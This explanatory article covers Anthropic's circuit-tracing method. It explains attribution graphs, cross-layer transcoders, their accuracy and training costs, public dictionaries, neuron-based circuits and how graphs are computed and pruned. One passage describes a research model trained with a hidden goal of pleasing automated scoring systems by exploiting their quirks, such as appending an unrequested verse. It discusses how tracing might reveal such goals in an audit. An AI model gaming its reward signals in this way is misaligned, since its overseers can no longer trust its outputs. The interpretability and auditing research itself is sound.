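# Attribution-graph circuit tracing: how much of a model's behaviour it explains, and at what cost in expert labour

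## What an attribution graph is and what it explains

Circuit tracing is a method for working out how a language model produced a particular piece of output. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it in March 2025. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a trained network. The method produces a diagram called an attribution graph, which shows the parts of the input and the intermediate steps inside the model that raised or lowered the score of the word it produced, with a number for the strength of each effect.

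Such a method is necessary because nobody writes a language model's internal procedures by hand. Engineers design the training process, which sets billions of numerical weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), observes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. People can inspect the weights, but they cannot tell from a list of billions of numbers why a model gave one answer and not another.

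### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and outputs one token. It then adds that token to the sequence and runs again. A 500-token reply therefore takes 500 predictions, each based on the prompt and the tokens already produced.

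Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of layers. Circuit tracing relies on a way of describing them that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. Each layer then takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. After *n* pairs of layers it holds

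x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where x₀ is the token's original vector, each *a* is the output of an attention layer and each *m* is the output of an MLP layer. (The formula leaves out normalization, a rescaling step before each layer.) At the top of the stack, a last operation converts the vector at the final position into the scores for the next token.

The residual stream only carries information between layers, and a late layer can read what an early layer wrote even with dozens of layers in between. Because the stream's content is a sum, a researcher can separate the terms and examine how much each contributed to the final score. Attribution graphs build on that property.

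An attention layer moves information between token positions. It contains multiple heads that run in parallel, and each head has an attention pattern, which is a set of weights that determine how much each position reads from each earlier one. If a prompt mentions Dallas early on and the model has to use that fact at the last word, attention carries the information there. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer operates within a single position. It passes the vector at that position through many simple units called neurons, each of which responds to a weighted combination of its inputs. According to Barez and colleagues, MLP layers often transform information and retrieve facts, while attention layers mainly route and combine information.

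### Why single neurons are hard to read, and what features are

Neurons are poor units for explaining a language model because few of them respond to just one thing. Most are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. An analyst learns very little from knowing that this neuron was active on a prompt. Neurons do work as units of explanation in some image-recognition networks, where researchers have found neurons that respond cleanly to a curve at a certain angle.

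A likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore assign a direction to each of a very large number of concepts, with some interference, meaning that when one concept is active, others appear to be slightly active too. Interference stays low if each concept is rare, since rare concepts seldom occur together.

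*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed superposition in very small networks. The researchers trained a network to store five made-up properties of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When all five properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposing pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment proves that superposition occurs in networks trained on synthetic data, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what to generalize to real networks. Researchers studying larger models think superposition probably explains polysemantic neurons, but they haven't demonstrated it as cleanly in those models.

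If concepts are directions spread across many neurons, an analyst needs a way to recover those directions. The usual tool is a sparse dictionary, a second network that researchers train to reproduce the first network's internal activity accurately, with a penalty for using many units at once. The resulting units are active on few inputs and often correspond to a concept that a person can name. In circuit tracing, a feature is one of these units, though the wider literature uses the word for any internal representation of a concept. Anthropic's dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the MLP layers, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

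An analyst labels a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and looking at which output tokens it promotes. The resulting labels, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", are rough. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that they made numerous labelling mistakes even on two-digit addition, where they could later check every feature against every possible sum. For example, they mistook a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 for one that detects any sum ending in 5. For topics such as refusal or deception, there is no complete table of cases to check labels against.

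### The two papers of March 2025

Anthropic published two papers on 27 March 2025, with largely the same authors. *Circuit Tracing* explains how to train the dictionary, build the graph, cut it down to a readable size and test it. Most of its measurements come from an 18-layer research model. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released in October 2024. The paper's case studies include arithmetic, rhyming verse, invented answers and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training).

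In the simplest of these cases, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have memorized the whole sentence, or it might have worked out the state first and then its capital. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" feed a group that promotes naming some capital city. The Texas features and this group both feed features that promote "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

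That picture is simplified in several ways. Its boxes are supernodes, groups of features that the analysts judged to play the same role on this prompt. The underlying graph describes a replacement model, in which dictionary features replace the MLP layers, so it gives only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku that still needs testing. For the Dallas prompt, the researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and switching on features for California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step matters to the answer, but it does not confirm every other connection in the graph.

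### One token, one prompt, one model

An attribution graph explains one output token, on one prompt, in one model. Each part of that statement restricts what a reader may conclude.

The graph traces influences backwards from a single output position. It can include several candidates for that position, weighted by probability, and it covers earlier positions but not later ones. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" at the end of a rhyming couplet, they found features for "rabbit" already active on the line break before the second line. An analyst can therefore use a single graph to find preparation for a word several tokens ahead, but only by picking the right word to trace.

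When a reply is longer than one word, the choice of which token to graph becomes part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to please the automated scoring systems used in training, including by catering to their known quirks. One supposed quirk was that these systems gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Asked for a one-line poem, the model wrote the line and then added a rhyme that began "And now". The researchers computed a graph for "And", one of about forty words in the reply, because the unrequested verse starts there. They could make this sensible choice because they knew which behaviour they were looking for. Explaining the wording of the rest of the verse would require another graph for each token, and someone would then have to combine the graphs into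 a single account. There is no established procedure for combining them. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits (the internal pathways behind a behaviour) are also restricted to a specific token, and that summarizing a computation across many generated tokens remains difficult.

An attribution graph covers only one prompt because of how it is built. To make the arithmetic tractable, the method fixes the attention patterns at their values on that prompt, and it adds corrections for whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce there. Changing the wording alters both, so the analyst has to compute a new graph. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the original graphs also do not explain why a head read from one position and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to fill that gap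 four months later. Earlier circuit research often looked for the mechanism behind a whole task, averaged over many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave up that generality to describe a single case in more detail. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call their examples "existence proofs". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate on other prompts but say they cannot guarantee it.

A dictionary is specific to the network it was trained on. Lindsey and colleagues trained a separate one, with 10 million features, for the model with the hidden goal. The Dallas graph is a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, and researchers would need to test whether a later Claude model reaches "Austin" in the same way.

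### Why this matters to an audit

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the papers, reported that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits, even on a prompt of only tens of words.

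The same announcement claims that tracing a model's actual reasoning opens new possibilities for auditing AI systems, and it cites the model with the hidden goal as a demonstration. This would appeal to an auditor because behavioural testing cannot rule out a dangerous capability. One successful attempt shows that a model has the capability, but no number of failed attempts shows that it doesn't. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent, along with detecting intentions that do not show in the output, among the tasks that require examining a model's internal mechanisms.

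An attribution graph can support the claim that a certain mechanism was active when the model produced a certain token. An audit usually has to support a different kind of claim, for instance that no concealed goal influences the model's answers to the public. That requires audit-level coverage, meaning enough explained behaviour, chosen by a stated sampling rule, to justify a statement about the model as a whole. Case studies cannot provide this, however accurate each one is, because researchers selected them for being interesting and for having worked. Barez and colleagues also find that papers across the field often present carefully chosen examples and may leave out failures and coverage statistics.

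Anyone drafting or assessing an audit proposal therefore needs to know what each figure measures. "About a quarter" is the share of the researchers' chosen prompts on which they judged the method successful, and "a few hours" is the time needed for one short prompt. A proposal to "trace the model's reasoning" should state which prompts the auditors will sample, which token in each reply they will explain, what will count as an explanation, and how many hours of trained labour the budget allows for each prompt.

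## How the cross-layer transcoder stands in for the model, and what it costs

An attribution graph depends on how well its dictionary copies the model's MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for their 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The encoder, the decoders and the two losses

A CLT has as many layers as the model, and each feature belongs to one layer. At layer *k*, for a given token position, the CLT reads the residual stream xₖ and computes how active each of that layer's features is:

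fₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

The encoder Eₖ is a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying it by xₖ gives each feature a score, which is high when the residual stream contains the pattern the feature detects. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature has its own threshold, which training adjusts. Few scores exceed their thresholds, so the list fₖ is almost all zeros.

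An ordinary transcoder would use fₖ to reproduce the output of layer *k*'s MLP and nothing else. In a CLT, a feature reads from one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed MLP output at layer *k* is therefore a sum over every layer up to *k*:

m̂ₖ = D₁→ₖ f₁ + D₂→ₖ f₂ + … + Dₖ→ₖ fₖ

Each D is a decoder matrix that converts the activity of one layer's features into a contribution to one layer's output. A feature at layer 3 of a 20-layer model has 18 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 20, so it can contribute differently to each layer's output.

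Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the CLT's outputs are from the true MLP outputs mₖ:

Σₖ ‖m̂ₖ − mₖ‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. On its own, this loss would favour using as many features as possible, so the researchers add a sparsity penalty:

λ Σₖ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₖ,ᵢ‖ · fₖ,ᵢ)

Here fₖ,ᵢ is the activity of feature *i* at layer *k*, and dₖ,ᵢ is that feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a clearly active feature adds about 1 to the sum however strong it is, and the penalty approximates a count of active features. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every activity and enlarging the decoders to compensate. The researchers choose two constants: λ sets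 the weight of the penalty, and *c* sets how soon tanh levels off.

Ameisen and colleagues use the sparsity coefficient λ to trade accuracy against readability. They aimed for active features per token in the low hundreds, because early trials suggested that graphs at that level were interpretable. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they raised λ as the dictionary grew to keep the number of active features from growing too. That number therefore partly reflects a design choice as well as the model itself.

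### Why transcoders suit circuits better than sparse autoencoders

Much of the earlier work on features used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE also has an encoder and a decoder, but researchers train it to reproduce its own input. An SAE that reads the residual stream after layer 10 reconstructs that same residual stream, so an analyst learns which concepts are present at that point but not how the model computed them.

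The difference matters when the analyst wants to draw an arrow between two features. Suppose an SAE finds a "Dallas" feature before an MLP layer and a "Texas" feature after it. The MLP between them has thousands of neurons, each applying a nonlinear function. The effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" therefore depends on everything else that is active and can't be expressed exactly as a single number.

A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the analyst no longer has to trace through the MLP's neurons. Its output is a weighted sum of its features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for Google's public collection of dictionaries, that this makes transcoders particularly useful for circuits, because the direct connection between two features is linear once the analyst also fixes the attention patterns. The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activity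 multiplied by a fixed weight, and the arrows into a feature add up to its score.

However, the exactness applies only to the stand-in, since a transcoder could reproduce an MLP's output by different steps from the MLP's own.

### What features gain by writing to several layers

Training a separate transcoder for each layer is simpler, but the same concept then appears repeatedly in the graph. In many language models, the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so information from an early layer becomes relatively faint unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders represent each repetition as a new feature, which adds another node to the graph.

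Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", to which the answer is Denmark. Per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, each a Copenhagen feature. The CLT collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. For an example prompt of this kind, the average path from an input token to the output was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. Shorter paths give the analyst fewer links to interpret and reduce the risk that a single missing feature breaks the path.

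Cross-layer features also let the analyst trace more of the output back to the prompt. On the text "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens in the CLT graph, compared with 37% in the per-layer graph. The rest started at error nodes, which represent what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. These figures come from one prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found the same ordering on average over their test prompts. McDougall and colleagues also found that CLTs generally gave sparser graphs on Google's Gemma 3 1B. Their result is not fully independent, since McDougall also co-wrote *Circuit Tracing* and the comparison uses Anthropic's measure of influence.

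The collapsed chain may be less accurate, though. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph is simpler because it omits a real part of the mechanism.

### How closely the CLT matches the model

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error, averaged across layers and measured relative to the size of what it was reconstructing, was about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, had three times as many features (30 million), with 235 active on an average token, but its error was still almost twice as high, at 21.7%.

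Making a dictionary larger reduces the error, with diminishing returns, but it can also make features too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. Features became less general as the dictionary grew. An analyst who wants the concept "about to say *during*" has to combine several features by hand.

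A stricter test is to run the replacement model on its own, with CLT features in place of every MLP, and check whether it predicts the same next token as the original. This is harder than reconstructing one layer at a time because errors can accumulate across layers. During training, the CLT receives its inputs from the original model, but in the replacement model those inputs are affected by its own errors at earlier layers. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model matched the original's top token on 50% of test prompts.

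The researchers measured the 50% match rate on passages sampled at random from a public collection of text, keeping only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The upper limit removed what they called "boring" tokens, where almost any rough copy of the model would succeed, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. But the filter also removed every token that the original model got wrong, so the test doesn't measure how well the CLT copies the model's mistakes, which an auditor would especially want to examine.

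The 50% figure comes from the research model, not the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model's CLT had about half the reconstruction error of Haiku's, and there is no good reason to assume that Haiku's CLT would do as well.

The 50% figure also doesn't measure the share of behaviour that circuit tracing can explain. Researchers draw attribution graphs from the local replacement model, which adds back what the CLT misses on a given prompt so that the output matches exactly. A graph can be informative even when the CLT alone would have chosen the wrong token, and a correct choice doesn't guarantee a readable graph.

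### What training costs

Ameisen and colleagues did not publish how much compute it took to train their own CLTs, but they did estimate the compute needed to train CLTs for two of Google's open models. They measured it in hours on an H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. For Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, a CLT with 2 million features trained on 1 billion tokens would take roughly 210 H100-hours. For Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 5 million features trained on 3 billion tokens would take roughly 3,844. The second model is four and a half times as large as the first, but its CLT would take about 18 times as much compute, partly because the estimate assumes more features and more training text.

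The transcoder's size also rises steeply with the number of layers. Every feature needs a decoder vector for each layer from its own to the top, so the number of decoder vectors grows with the square of the number of layers. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. If features write to their own layer as well as later ones, there are 136 pairs of source and target layers, which gives about 18 billion decoder weights, many times the number of weights in the model itself.

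CLT-Forge, an open-source library published in March 2026, covers everything from training the CLT to displaying the graphs. The Llama run used 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. Its number of features multiplied by its number of tokens was about a sixth of the figure in Anthropic's estimate for Gemma 2 2B, yet it took almost two-thirds as many H100-hours. Anthropic's estimate assumes the processors run at half their peak speed, so a budget based on it is probably too low for a team without highly optimized code.

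Training also requires a lot of storage. Recording the original model's internal activity once and reusing it is faster than recomputing it throughout training, but for this small model the recording took up about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues compressed it to around 4, using a method that introduces a 12.5% error of its own. They also save computation by looking up only the decoder vectors of active features instead of multiplying through all of them. Even with these savings, they describe CLTs as resource-intensive to train and analyse.

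Training a CLT for a production model would take much more compute. The Claude 3.5 Haiku CLT had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers gives 32 times the corresponding product in the Gemma 2 9B estimate. If Haiku had the same number and width of layers as Gemma 2 9B, the same assumptions would give over 120,000 H100-hours. Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. A company that trains such models could afford that much GPU time, but most academic groups and small auditing firms could not.

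Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. Its extra decoders make a CLT take more compute per feature, but it needs fewer features to reach the same quality. Ameisen and colleagues also say that teams that find per-layer transcoders easier to build can expect interesting results from them.

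### What happens when the model changes

Researchers train the cross-layer transcoder once per model and can then draw any number of graphs. In an audit of thousands of prompts, the training compute per prompt is small. This works less well if the developer keeps changing the model.

When the developer replaces the model with a newly trained one, the old CLT won't work on the new model, because its encoders and decoders refer to directions in the old model's residual stream. Somebody has to train a new CLT and label its features. An auditor's catalogue of features from the old model also loses most of its value.

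A fine-tuned model, which a developer has trained further on a smaller set of examples, may not need new dictionaries trained from scratch. McDougall and colleagues needed dictionaries for both the base and the chat versions of Gemma 3. For the chat versions, they continued training the base models' dictionaries on activity recorded while the chat models responded to user prompts from public datasets. They cite earlier work at Google DeepMind in which most SAE features carried over from a base model to its chat version. Some users skip the extra training. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used open-source library for drawing these graphs, includes a demonstration that applies base-model transcoders to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

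Apparently no one has published a measurement of how much accuracy a CLT loses when the underlying model is fine-tuned. The SAE result is encouraging but doesn't settle the question, because an SAE reconstructs what the model represents, while a transcoder approximates what its MLP layers compute. Fine-tuning might change how the model uses its concepts without changing the concepts themselves. Even if the average loss of accuracy is small, the old CLT might miss most of the new behaviour, such as a goal acquired in the latest round of training.

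An auditor can check whether the existing CLT still fits the fine-tuned model by running it on that model's activity and comparing the reconstruction error with the error on the original model. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a CLT. The auditor should measure the error on the kind of prompts under investigation as well as on general text.

### Which models have public transcoders

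Anyone who uses a public dictionary doesn't have to train one. The table includes the dictionaries listed in *circuit-tracer* as of May 2026, those that McDougall and colleagues describe, and a set for Alibaba's Qwen3 models that the company BluelightAI says it has released.

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
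| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes, with 524,000 features |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | Yes | None in Gemma Scope 2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | Released by BluelightAI, for unspecified sizes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None listed | Yes |

Public CLTs existed before CLT-Forge, although Draye and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source implementation for a model with a billion parameters. In August 2025, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries and graphs, announced CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B in its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, along with a training library from the research group EleutherAI.

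Most of the CLTs are for models of 2 billion parameters or fewer, and the exception is the one for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Google provides per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only up to 1 billion. McDougall and colleagues say multi-layer dictionaries take far more resources to train. For newer open models, volunteers often publish SAEs first. Neuronpedia's catalogue includes SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but these cannot produce the exact linear graphs described above.

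All of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Training a transcoder requires recording a model's internal activity, so outsiders cannot make one for a closed model such as Claude. External auditors of a closed model would need the developer to supply either a transcoder or access to the model's internals.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University and the research organization Transluce, question whether training a dictionary is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they argue that circuits of ordinary MLP neurons can be as small and accurate as circuits of SAE features. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training, introduce no reconstruction error and remain available after every round of fine-tuning.

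Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons. First, previous studies tested the individual numbers in the MLP's output instead of the activity of its neurons. An MLP computes its neurons' activity and then multiplies it by a matrix, which mixes the neurons together, to produce the output it adds to the residual stream. Using the neurons' own activity made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the rest of the gap came from the method for scoring each neuron's importance. The group replaced a common method, which needed ten backward passes through the model, with RelP, which needs one. Like an attribution graph, RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed for a given prompt.

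Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and a grammar task. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The score is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. The researchers selected the most important neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, then took 40 new pairs and set every neuron outside the selection to its average value. They calculated

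faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

where "with nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A value of 1 means that the selected neurons alone preserve the model's preference. About 200 neurons were enough to come close to 1, which matched the SAE features.

The result so far covers only the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important ones, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections between them to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram. The grammar task is also simple and highly regular, so it gives little indication of how many neurons a refusal or a long chain of reasoning would involve.

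Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like Anthropic's, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer as expected for five of the six. Adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions, which is strong evidence that some individual neurons have a clear and important role.

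The paper leaves open whether neurons can replace CLTs. It compares neurons with SAEs but does not test them against a CLT on the same prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed neurons, but they selected neurons crudely, by setting every neuron below a certain activity to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's group did not try selecting neurons by their influence on the output. The two findings are therefore compatible, and a comparison between CLTs and neurons selected by influence, on the same prompts, is still missing.

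Using neurons also brings back the labelling problem that dictionaries were meant to solve. In the Dallas circuit, one neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The descriptions came from an earlier project, in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron and a second model helped to select the best. Somebody would have to repeat that work for every new model. The researchers chose 23 of 257 neurons because they could make sense of them, but the other 234 also contributed to the answer. The first limitation Arora and colleagues list is that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

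## How a graph is computed and pruned for one prompt

To explain a model's response to a prompt, researchers apply the trained transcoder to the prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature affected every later one. They then prune most of the resulting graph so that a person can read the rest.

### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with transcoder features often changes the model's answer, so a graph of the plain replacement model could explain a word that the original never produced. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its internal values and make three changes:

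- CLT features take over from the MLP neurons.
- The attention patterns keep their recorded values. So do the normalization denominators, which are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to rescale it before each layer.
- At every layer and token position, a constant makes up the difference between the original MLP output and the CLT's version of it.

On that prompt, the local replacement model then has exactly the same internal values and output scores as the original. This match is not evidence that the CLT is accurate, because any CLT would produce it, however bad. Even if a CLT produced only zeros, the constants would equal the full MLP outputs and the scores would still match the original's. A better CLT moves more of the computation out of the constants and into features that an analyst can read.

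The local replacement model also matches the original model only on the recorded run. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point on a curve and less accurate farther away. If an experimenter changes a feature, the two models may respond differently.

The three changes make the effects between features linear, which means that doubling a cause doubles its effect and that the effects of several causes add up. An ordinary transformer breaks this rule in three places:

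- MLP neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs. The CLT features bypass them.
- An attention pattern depends on the residual stream at two positions at once, so a feature can change where a head reads as well as what it finds there. With the pattern fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions, and no feature can alter the weights.
- A normalization denominator depends on the whole vector, so each feature's effect depends on every other feature. With the denominator fixed, normalization is multiplication by a constant.

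The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- **Token nodes** stand for the vectors of the prompt's tokens.
- **Feature nodes** stand for active features. A feature that is active at three token positions has three nodes.
- **Error nodes** stand for the constants that correct the CLT. There is one for each MLP layer at each position, and they have no inputs.
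- **Output nodes** stand for candidate next tokens. The researchers include the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, with a maximum of ten. In the cases they studied, fewer than three were usually enough.

Edges lead from token, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. If the source *s* is a feature, the weight of its edge to a target *t* is

edge(s → t) = fₛ × w(s → t)

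where fₛ is the activity of the source feature on this prompt and w(s → t) is the virtual weight between the two nodes. The weight is "virtual" because the original model doesn't store it anywhere. It has to be calculated from the source's decoder vectors, the target's encoder vector and everything that lies between them:

w(s → t) = Σₗ dₛ,ₗ · Jₗ · eₜ

The sum covers every layer *l* from the source's layer up to the one just below the target. The decoder vector dₛ,ₗ is what the source feature writes to layer *l* per unit of activity, and eₜ is the pattern that the target feature detects. The matrix Jₗ describes how the frozen model carries information from layer *l* at the source's position to the target's layer and position, added up over all available routes. A route can stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or pass through an attention head, which multiplies the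 vector by the recorded attention weight and by a matrix belonging to that head. Token and error nodes use the same formula, with a single vector in place of the activity and the decoder vectors.

A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges:

input to t = Σₛ edge(s → t)

If the input exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature's activity equals the input. The graph therefore accounts for all of a feature's activity, including the part that comes from error nodes. The formula printed in *Circuit Tracing* leaves out the source activities, but the accompanying text describes the sum of edges given here.

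Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The model gives this token a probability of 99.2%, so the graph needs only one output node. One intermediate feature promotes continuations that begin with "DA". In the interactive version of the graph, the strongest inputs to this feature are a feature for "digital" (0.098) and one from the "Analytics" group (0.083). The third strongest (0.071) is an error node, so the analyst cannot trace that part of the feature's activity any further. Some inputs are negative. For example, a feature that promotes short acronyms slightly suppresses the "DA" feature (−0.020).

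The "Digital" and "Analytics" features are active on those words, while the "DA" feature is active at the end of the prompt, so the edges between them must pass through attention heads.

### What it costs to compute the edges

With a transcoder, the software can calculate all the edges into one node together. It runs a backward pass from the target's encoder vector, which is the procedure that training uses to work out how each internal value affects a result. It blocks the pass at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, so that only the linear routes remain. The pass yields a vector for every earlier layer and position, and the software multiplies these by what each source wrote there to get the edge weights. It then repeats this for the next target.

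An older approach switches off one feature at a time and reruns the model to measure how much each feature affects the output. This takes about *n* runs for *n* active features and doesn't separate a feature's direct effect on another from effects that pass through intermediate features. A similar number of backward passes gives every direct effect. According to *circuit-tracer*, these values are exact, whereas faster gradient-based methods only estimate them.

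According to Ameisen and colleagues, the computation needed for a graph grows linearly with the number of active features, and most of it goes into backward passes through the original model. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt would have about 2,350 feature nodes and need about as many backward passes. The open-source library runs 256 of them at once by default. For a prompt this short, the computation takes little time compared with the hours a person then spends reading the graph.

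Computing a graph is harder for longer prompts. Doubling the number of tokens roughly doubles the number of active features, and each backward pass also has to cover twice as much text. The table of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a 1,000-token prompt would have 235,000 feature nodes and a table of about 55 billion entries.

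Ameisen and colleagues compute only part of the graph. They start by finding the inputs to the output nodes, then repeatedly pick the nodes with the most estimated influence on the output and find the inputs to those. They stop at a preset number of nodes and treat the unexplored ones as errors. The default limit in *circuit-tracer* is 7,500 feature nodes. At Haiku's average number of active features per token, that would cover all the active features on only about 32 tokens. A graph of a long document is therefore incomplete even before pruning, although the missing nodes are those estimated to have the least influence on the output.

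### Influence along every path

An edge measures only a direct effect, but a feature may influence the output mostly through other features. Deciding which nodes to keep therefore requires a score that covers every path from a node to the output.

In a small example with invented numbers, "Texas" receives 3 from "Dallas" and 1 from an error node. The output, "Austin", receives 2 from "Texas", 1 from "Dallas" and 1 from a second error node.

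The calculation first divides each node's inputs by their total, so that they sum to 1. "Texas" gets 0.75 of its input from "Dallas" and 0.25 from the first error node. "Austin" gets 0.5 from "Texas", 0.25 from "Dallas" and 0.25 from the second error node. The calculation then multiplies the values along each path and adds up the paths. "Dallas" reaches "Austin" directly, with a strength of 0.25, and through "Texas", with a strength of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

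| Source | Directly to "Austin" | Through "Texas" | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| First error node | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Second error node | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Texas" | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

The influence scores of the three nodes with no inputs, "Dallas" and the two error nodes, add up to 1. In this example, 62.5% of the influence on "Austin" starts at "Dallas" and 37.5% starts at the error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

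A real graph has far too many paths to list, so Ameisen and colleagues use matrices. Let A be a table with a row for every target and a column for every source, containing the normalized edges. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ gives all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix B adds them together:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The second form holds because (I − A)(I + A + A² + …) = I, as every term except the first cancels. The sum in the second bracket therefore equals (I − A)⁻¹, and subtracting I leaves B. The series always ends because edges lead only from earlier layers to later ones, so every path is finite. In the small example it ends after A², and the "Austin" row of B contains the totals in the table. If a graph has several output nodes, the researchers average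 their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

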